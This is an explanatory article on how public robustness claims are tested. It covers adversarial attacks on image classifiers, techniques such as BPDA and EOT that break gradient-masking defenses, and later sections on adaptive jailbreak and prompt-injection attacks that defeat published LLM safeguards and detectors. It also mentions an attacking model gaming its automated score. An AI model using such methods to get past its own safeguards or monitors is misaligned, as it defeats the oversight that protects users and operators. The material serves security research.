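# How public claims of robustness shape the adversarial testing of AI defenses

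## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

A robustness claim is a public statement that a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Developers make such claims about image classifiers, spam filters, chatbots and software agents that act on a user's behalf, usually when they publish a defense or release a model. Other people test the claim by attacking the system. This adversarial testing happens inside companies before a release, in university laboratories afterwards, and sometimes in public contests with prize money.

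A recent example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It is dated 1 September and says: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Taken literally, the sentence describes what Anthropic knew on that date, so it would remain true even if someone outside the company discovered a critical jailbreak in October. Many readers will take it as a claim about the model, roughly that nobody can easily use it to cause serious harm, and the October discovery would refute that claim. Anyone who wants to check the sentence has to settle which reading to test, then what "critical" means, who looked for jailbreaks and for how long.

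### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Researchers worked out most of the vocabulary of robustness on image classifiers, where it can be defined precisely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give two definitions of an adversarial example in the slides for a talk on their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They call the first, an input crafted to fool a neural network, correct but hard to formalize. The second is incomplete but easy to formalize, and it is the one researchers measure. Under this definition, an adversarial example for a classifier f and an image x with correct label y is an altered image x + δ, where the size of the change δ is at most some small number ε and the classifier's answer f(x + δ) is wrong.

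The size of a change to an image is commonly measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that a small enough change leaves the picture's content alone, so the right answer stays the same and a different answer is a mistake. They concede that real attackers observe no such limit, but argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

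Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under the worst permitted change to each image:

robust accuracy = average over test pairs (x, y) of [ minimum over all δ of size ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) = y} ]

The term in braces is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every permitted δ. Measuring ordinary accuracy takes one run of the model per image, but measuring robust accuracy requires a search that is far too large to finish. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and a limit of 8/255 lets each take up to 17 values. Random sampling hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion and a tester who tries a million random cases. The tester has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

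Testers therefore use attacks, which are procedures that search for a δ that fools the model. Many use the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed a little. If an attack succeeds on an image, that image does not count as robust. If it fails, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a δ that works. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the images that survive include any the attack missed as well as all the robust ones. For example, an attack that always sets δ to zero gives an upper limit equal to the model's ordinary accuracy.

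An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a model labels ten images correctly when nobody has altered them. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 7. The model can also be fooled on image 8, but neither attack finds a way. No attack within the limit can fool it on images 9 and 10.

| Test | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 100% |
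| Attack A | 1–4 | 60% |
| Attack B | 3–7 | 50% |
| A and B, worst result for each image | 1–7 | 30% |
| Every permitted change | 1–8 | 20% |

A developer who ran only attack A would honestly report 60%, three times the true figure. Averaging the two attacks gives 55%, which is also far too high. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to take the worst result for each image, as in the fourth row, because an attacker can choose a different method for each target. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) turned that advice into a standard tool, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and keeps the worst outcome. Three of them use the model's internals, and the fourth searches at random using only its output scores. Individual attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well. In the example, the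 worst-case figure of 30% is still too high because both attacks missed image 8, and no list of attacks can guarantee that a tester will find every such image.

To detect a weak test, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that a larger ε makes an attack succeed more often, that a very large ε reduces the model to guessing, and that doubling the number of search steps doesn't change the result. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs should also do worse than one who sees its internals. If the reverse happens, the likely cause is obfuscated gradients, a property of some defenses that hides the signal attacks follow without removing the weakness. A test can pass all these checks and still be weak, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as sufficient.

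### Why one success counts for more than many failures

Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted attack, so a developer who claims that no permitted attack works is also making a claim about attacks that nobody has invented. One working attack refutes the claim, but failed attacks can only support it, and how much they do depends on the effort and skill behind them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and Athalye and colleagues say in their slides that the purpose of an evaluation is to fail to show that the defense is wrong. For some models, a mathematical proof can guarantee robustness (certified robustness), but only against attacks of a stated kind and size.

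A single successful attack refutes a robustness claim only if it falls within the claim's threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. If a developer claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), Carlini and colleagues hold that an attacker must stay under 1.5 to claim to have broken the defense. An attack that succeeds under some other measure may reveal something useful about the system, but the developer never claimed to resist it.

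They also connect the threat model to falsifiability, the requirement that some possible experiment could contradict a scientific claim. Without stated limits on the attacker, a critic can trivially refute any defense, for instance by imagining an attacker who rewrites the model's weights. The developer, in turn, can dismiss any successful attack by saying the defense was not meant to stop that attacker.

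The slides give an example of a claim that rules out both moves. It states that the model has 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when L2 distortion is less than 5 and the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals (white-box knowledge). To refute it, a critic has to fool the model on enough images to push its accuracy below 90%, and anyone with the model and the photographs can try.

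### What changes with language models

Attacks on chatbots have no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. An attacker may type anything, at any length, over many turns, and somebody has to judge the free-text output. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes robustness harder both to define and to achieve. If any prompt that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat a harmful paragraph counts, although it reveals nothing. If another language model does the judging, as is now customary, an attack may fool the judge as well as the target. A developer could even build the judge into the defense and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. The paper also notes that some researchers disagree and think jailbreaks may be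 the simpler problem, since a developer only has to prevent a behavior whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to give the right answer in every context.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new method for each one. Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection but is normally the attacker in a jailbreak.

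Many developers add safety classifiers, separate automated systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Stopping more dangerous requests can mean blocking more harmless ones too. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to stop, within which its classifiers also block harmless requests, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of how much the defense hinders ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues similarly ask for image classifiers' accuracy both with and without an attack.

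Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. A public challenge lets anyone attack the system, usually with a prize and a deadline. A bug bounty is a standing or invitation-only programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses.

### The parts of a claim

A reader can analyze any robustness claim by asking which system, attacker, and harm it covers, how much effort went into the testing, and what the testers found.

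The system being tested often includes more than the model. In July 2026, attackers had a success rate of zero against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in tests of browser-based prompt injection. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that this result holds only with Auto Mode switched on, a feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Rando and colleagues note that companies also update closed models silently, so an outsider who repeats a test a month later may be attacking a different system.

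A threat model first specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and many attackers fall somewhere between. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for a credible threat model, which is that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send it queries.

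The word "critical" in the Fable 5.1 sentence refers to harm. The system card links to a draft scale on which Anthropic grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been grave, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Whether a model has a critical jailbreak therefore depends partly on what other tools can do at the time, so a claim about it can become true or false without any change to the model.

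Casual claims of robustness most often leave out the attacker's effort. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A company could publish any of these figures, and readers couldn't calculate the larger ones from the smallest. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured 63% suggests that attacks succeed quickly against some targets and almost never against others. For the newer Opus 5, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced figures of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

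Researchers disagree about whether the effort an attack takes should count toward robustness. The 2018 paper holds that if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds against one defense and one second against another, the slower one is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues likewise tell testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. That standard suits a study of worst cases, but a company that protects a product usually has a more modest aim, to make attacks too expensive for most people. Some testers now measure that expense. The research organization FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four models. Both approaches are defensible, but a claim based on one cannot rebut the results of a test based on the other.

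The last part of a robustness claim is what the testers found, and wording matters most here. The value of a statement that begins "We have not found" depends on the search behind it, so a reader has to consult the Fable 5.1 card's sections on internal and external robustness testing to judge that sentence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next version as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", a phrase that no single experiment could contradict. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, it made a comparison instead, calling the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection". To refute the comparison, a critic would have to show that some rival breaks less often, not just that Opus 4.5 can be broken.

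### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and opponents can study a system for years, so a defense that depends on a secret design will stop working at some point that nobody can predict. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They write that a developer may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each query meet these conditions, but a fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of a large commercial model are also a poor choice of secret, because replacing them means training the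 model again.

For testing, the principle implies that the attacker should know the defense. A ready-made attack run with default settings was tuned against older defenses, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues instead want testers to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a strong adaptive evaluation as necessary for any convincing claim that a technique improves robustness. A model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but a model that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against someone who has read its documentation.

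This puts outside testers of commercial products at a disadvantage. They seldom see the design, so when they find nothing, their result is weaker evidence of robustness than an insider's would be. Carlini and colleagues urge developers of academic defenses to publish their code and trained models, which makes the defenses easier to check. They note in a footnote that when Athalye and colleagues re-examined a group of published defenses in 2018, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

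## Published image-classifier defenses, tested again by outsiders

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later studies had shown to be ineffective by early 2025. The developers had usually attacked their own defenses before publishing and reported good results, so much of what outsiders learned by retesting concerns how a developer's own test can fail.

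### Defensive distillation

In the mid-2010s, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, one of the first defenses to win wide attention. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax can first divide every score by a temperature, T, and a high T makes the probabilities less extreme. The developers trained one network at a high temperature, then trained a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They ran the second network at T = 1. They expected training on less extreme probabilities to make the network less sensitive to small changes in an image, and the attacks they tried mostly failed.

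The attacks failed for a numerical reason. Training at a high temperature produces very large scores, and at T = 1 the softmax turns these into probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. Suppose the correct class scores 0 and its only rival scores −200. The rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2016, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains that dividing the scores by a large constant is a simple way to do it. Dividing by 100 gives scores of 0 and −2, a rival probability of 12% and a usable gradient. The division never changes which score is highest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of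 robustness testing, traces the arms race between defenses and attacks to this break.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

The standard attack on an image classifier, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image a little at a time in the direction that raises the classifier's error:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here L measures the error on the correct label y, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. Proj limits each pixel to within ε of its original value. If the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change, and if the gradient is wrong, the changes don't reliably increase the error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sorts the defenses that spoil the gradient into three types and offers a technique against each.

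**Shattered gradients** come from operations that have no useful derivative. Many defenses put a clean-up step g in front of an ordinary classifier f and compute f(g(x)). If g rounds each pixel, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Unstable arithmetic can accidentally have the same effect.

The attacker's remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). An attack uses a network in two directions: a forward pass computes the answer, and a backward pass works back from the answer to the pixels to find the gradient. BPDA keeps the real defense on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for g on the backward pass. A clean-up step should leave an image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is a function that does nothing and has a derivative of 1. At an image x̂ this gives:

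∇f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

Take an invented image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The defense rounds both to the nearest tenth. The classifier then subtracts the second pixel and 0.05 from the first, and answers "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" otherwise. The image is (0.62, 0.44), and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.10. The true gradient through the rounding is zero, so plain PGD stays where it started. With the stand-in, the gradient of the score is (1, −1), which tells the attacker to lower the first pixel and raise the second. Two steps of 0.05 are enough:

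| Step | Image | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.62, 0.44) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.15 | dog |
| 1 | (0.57, 0.49) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.05 | dog |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.54) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.05 | cat |

The attacker has to keep the real rounding on the forward pass. An attacker who dropped it altogether might settle on (0.56, 0.52), where the unrounded score is −0.01 and the attack seems to have worked. But the defended classifier rounds that image to (0.6, 0.5) and still labels it "dog". Athalye and colleagues found that, against real defenses, using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes worked far worse than using it only on the backward pass, or didn't work at all.

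**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. If the classifier transforms each image at random before looking at it, a gradient computed for one transformation may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), follows the average gradient over many random draws t₁, …, tₖ:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x))]

One defense in the 2018 study resized each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 331 and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". EOT samples combinations at each step, so it doesn't have to try them all. It cut the classifier's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong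 ten times out of ten.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop on each image and feeds every result into the next calculation. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000. To avoid the loop, the attacker changes variables, writing x = h(z) for a differentiable function h that produces only images the loop leaves alone:

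g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The attacker then searches over z, so the calculation no longer includes the loop. Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits, replaces each incoming image with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues used this approach to find adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly and changes these images anyway, which spoils the attack. The attackers then used BPDA instead and fooled the classifier on 45% of images.

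### The defenses of ICLR 2018

According to the slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, thirteen papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, concerned defenses. The study examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. It left out two certified defenses and one that claimed only black-box robustness, which leaves one paper unexplained. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model its developers had stated. They first reproduced the published figures with the developers' own weaker attacks, to confirm that they had the right system, and they showed the developers their results.

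Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The table below covers the defenses for which the final paper gives both a published figure and its own. The rows use different image collections and attack limits, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy left |
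|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, plus adversarial training | Also trains on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
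| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks against an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

According to the slides, evaluation took up about half the length of most of the papers. But stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested only with a single-step attack. Its accuracy fell to zero once the attackers averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero.

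Two defenses held, and neither obfuscated its gradients. One was adversarial training in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed, which trains the network's weights θ on the worst images an attack can find:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The developers used PGD, a strong attack, to find the inner maximum during training. They had also tested for every known sign of a hidden gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the model kept 47% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031, and the attackers could not refute the published claim. They noted that the method was hard to use on a set as large as ImageNet and gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

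The robustness claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, but only because it was so modest that outside testers could disprove almost none of it. The developers had already run a strong attack on the defense and published the result, 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. Madry's model keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

Thermometer encoding reduced robustness when its developers combined it with adversarial training. The combination kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network learned to resist only that weak attack.

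Their own paper contained a sign that their white-box attack was too weak. It reduced the defended classifier's accuracy only to 80%, while attack images made on a different model reduced it to 67%, although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this among five warning signs. Two others are an attack that gains nothing from a larger ε and one that still fails on some images with no limit on ε, and the 2019 guide to testing defenses has similar checks. The remaining two are one-step attacks that succeed more often than attacks with many steps, and random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, that finds adversarial examples the gradient attack misses.

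An early revision of the paper said that every gradient-masking defense its authors knew of showed at least one sign from a slightly shorter list. The final version drops that sentence and says only that the signs may not cover all cases.

Athalye and colleagues also had to correct their main result. In the first version, posted on 1 February 2018, they described their sample as all the defenses accepted at the conference. They counted eight, found obfuscated gradients in seven, and reported breaking all seven. But the conference had accepted more than eight, some of them certified. In an early revision, they kept "7 of 8" but narrowed the class to non-certified defenses with white-box claims. They also downgraded the attack on Defense-GAN from a complete break that left 0% accuracy to a partial one that left 55%. In the final version, they added cascade adversarial training, which had withstood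 attack, making the count seven of nine.

The same seven defenses make up 88% of eight, 78% of nine and 54% of all thirteen papers, and nobody in this study tested the other four. Attackers need to state the scope of their claims as much as developers do. The final paper's conclusion describes circumventing "seven of nine accepted defenses", which is too broad because the nine were only some of the accepted defenses and one of the seven was only partly circumvented.

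### When developers had already tried adaptive attacks

Almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues, including Carlini and Madry, tested thirteen of the newer defenses, taken from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure. Most did no better than an undefended model. The attackers in 2018 had needed new techniques, but this time existing ones were enough, and the attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenses' developers had tried.

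The developers' tests fell short for different reasons. Many reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without fitting it to their own, and others stopped their attacks too soon. A defense called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its developers intended this to make the gradient useless. They tested it with 20 to 40 steps of gradient attacks and with attack images made on a separately trained copy, and reported 13.1% accuracy for the defense alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image to smooth out the jumps, and after 100 steps accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%.

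Some developers tested their defenses without attacking the defended system. One defense compressed each image and rebuilt it before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial examples for the plain classifier and then checked whether compression removed their effect. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even if an attacker changed 55 pixels, although other researchers had already shown that changing 25 can make people read a different digit. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole system, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool it, about the same as for a classifier with no defense.

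A defense may also detect mainly the traits of known attacks. *The Odds Are Odd*, a 2019 paper, proposed adding random noise to an image and measuring how the classifier's scores changed, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. The developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks produce images whose scores are either unusually unstable or unusually confident, and the detector checks for both. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched the photograph's. After they also accounted for the noise, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, though it still flagged some unaltered images.

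One defense combined several networks using error-correcting codes. The paper introducing it included a graph in which accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and cited this as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. But at ε = 0.5, an attacker can change each pixel by up to half of its 0-to-1 range, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray square. No classifier can then do better than guess, so accuracy near 40% meant that the attack had failed. It failed because a chain of logarithms in the code made the arithmetic unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms, ran several attacks from different starting points, and reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

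They contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses. All but one group replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked.

### Standard attacks and public rankings

If developers test their own work badly, one remedy is to stop letting them choose the attack. AutoAttack, the four-attack tool from 2020, did this, and Francesco Croce and colleagues used it for RobustBench, a public ranking they started the same year. Every submitted classifier is tested by the same method at the same ε, so a developer can no longer set a record simply by stopping an attack after ten steps.

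Stronger tests now lower the measured accuracy of models of this kind much less than they used to. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack for a group of RobustBench's ImageNet models, measured on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In 2018, the re-tests that broke defenses lowered accuracy by more than 30 points. The choice of attack can still change the order of two close models. One model scores 48.4% under PGD and another scores 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the second leads by 43.1% to 42.4%, a difference of seven images.

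The smaller corrections partly reflect which models enter the ranking. RobustBench's original rules call for classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, which excludes the three conditions that obfuscate gradients. A fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack works well on such classifiers, but a good score for any other defense may mean only that the defense makes AutoAttack fail, since the tool isn't tailored to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

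### Automating the attacker

Attacks on image defenses have long been automated. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple algorithms such as PGD broke most of these defenses far better than any person could by hand. People still had to read each defense and write code to adapt the attack to it, but language models can now write code.

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models can break image-classifier defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues used automatic filters to search 612,495 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses. By hand, they cut these to 211 that had public code and differed in ways that matter to an attacker. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. That left 46 papers with 51 working implementations. The researchers added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which implements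 the same kinds of ideas in clean, simple code.

An AI agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the usual limit. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half of what the classifier manages without an attack. The researchers split the work into the steps a person would take. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real defenses in March 2025, the agent got this far on the 51:

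| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier in a form an attack can use | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full PGD attack | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Later, the models got stuck on obfuscated gradients and never worked out a fix, although the remedies had been public for seven years. Even giving a model the published attack on a defense did not help it much.

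Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on clean code, breaking 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, so a test on the exercises alone would have badly overstated its skill. By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had reported higher scores in the conference version of the study. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses by itself, and a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Opus 4 is several generations behind the Claude models of late 2026, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

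These results already weaken the 2020 conclusion about automation. An agent could tailor attacks to more than a third of the real defenses, a task that had seemed to require an expert. Each attempt in the March tests cost between about 50 cents and four dollars.

More recent work has mostly moved to other targets. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) invented new white-box attack algorithms against language models without human involvement, and outperformed more than thirty existing methods. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum test for any new defense. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes tasks on models that its researchers had hardened by adversarial training with a one-step attack. These models are easier to attack than those trained with Madry's method, which uses many-step attacks and was the defense that Athalye and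 colleagues could not break.

If agents keep improving, a developer could run an adaptive attack for a few dollars before publishing, and a reader could repeat it. A failed attack would still be weak evidence that a defense is robust, because the 2025 agents often failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### How far the results reach

The failure rates in these studies depend on how the attackers chose their targets. The 2018 study retested every defense from one conference that its developers claimed was robust to white-box attacks, so "seven of nine" describes that class well. It left out defenses with only a black-box claim. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They fixed the list before they knew the results and reported all of them, but thirteen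 out of thirteen is still not a reliable estimate for defenses in general. *AutoAdvExBench* could include only code that still ran, which excluded 165 of its 211 candidate papers, and nobody knows whether those defenses were better or worse than the rest.

Publishing habits further bias the record toward successful attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that researchers do not usually count breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attackers tend to break eight or ten and publish the results together. Someone who attacks one defense for a month and fails has even less to publish. The 2018 slides are a welcome exception because they list the two defenses that had resisted attack, Defense-GAN partly and Madry's adversarial training entirely, and include an invitation for others to try breaking them.

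A break also applies to a particular implementation of an idea. Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the ideas they attacked may improve robustness. The benchmark's results deserve more caution because its researchers simplified some defenses or may have chosen poor settings, and they ask readers not to treat a successful attack there as a definitive break. The idea behind Defense-GAN, by contrast, failed completely in theory, but flaws in the code preserved 55% of the accuracy.

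Finally, only a few people carried out these attacks. Carlini helped break distillation and took part in the studies of 2018, 2020 and 2025, so the skill and interests of one small group shape much of what the field knows about failed defenses. The group has made its work easy to check by publishing attack code and showing results to the developers. At least one result has independent confirmation, because Hosseini and colleagues broke *The Odds Are Odd* in 2019 with a very similar attack.

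## Language-model defenses and products, tested again by outsiders

Outsiders have re-tested the safeguards of language models in two main ways. Some researchers build adaptive attacks on published defenses, as Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues did with image classifiers. These attacks can refute a developer's claim, but they don't allow a fair comparison between defenses. Other researchers run the same attacks against several commercial products, which does allow a fair comparison, but a product that withstands those attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to its defenses.

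### Twelve published defenses

Milad Nasr and thirteen colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. Most of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

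Three of the defenses add to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective instruction that its developers optimized against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers meant to detect hostile text.

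Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a screening model the incoming text along with an instruction to repeat a secret key, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the incoming data probably caused it.

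In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to propose more. Gradient methods carry over the approach that broke image classifiers, but text consists of separate words and word pieces, which an attacker can't adjust by a tiny amount. The best-known gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to choose a string of 20 word pieces, and Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense, RPO.

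In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and is trained toward those that score well. The researchers gave this model the part of each defense's paper that explains the method. Automated search leaves the attacking model unchanged but shows it promising earlier attempts, with scores from a second model, and asks for better ones. People can also improve attacks by trial and error, and the researchers recruited more than 500 people through a contest.

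For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successes by hand because automated scoring can reward the wrong behavior. Against StruQ, for example, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defense.

The table below compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones. The fixed-attack figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their developers. For the other defenses, Nasr and colleagues ran a standard injection template from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. All figures except Data Sentinel's are shares of attacked scenarios.

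| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | near zero (developers' figure) | every case tested |

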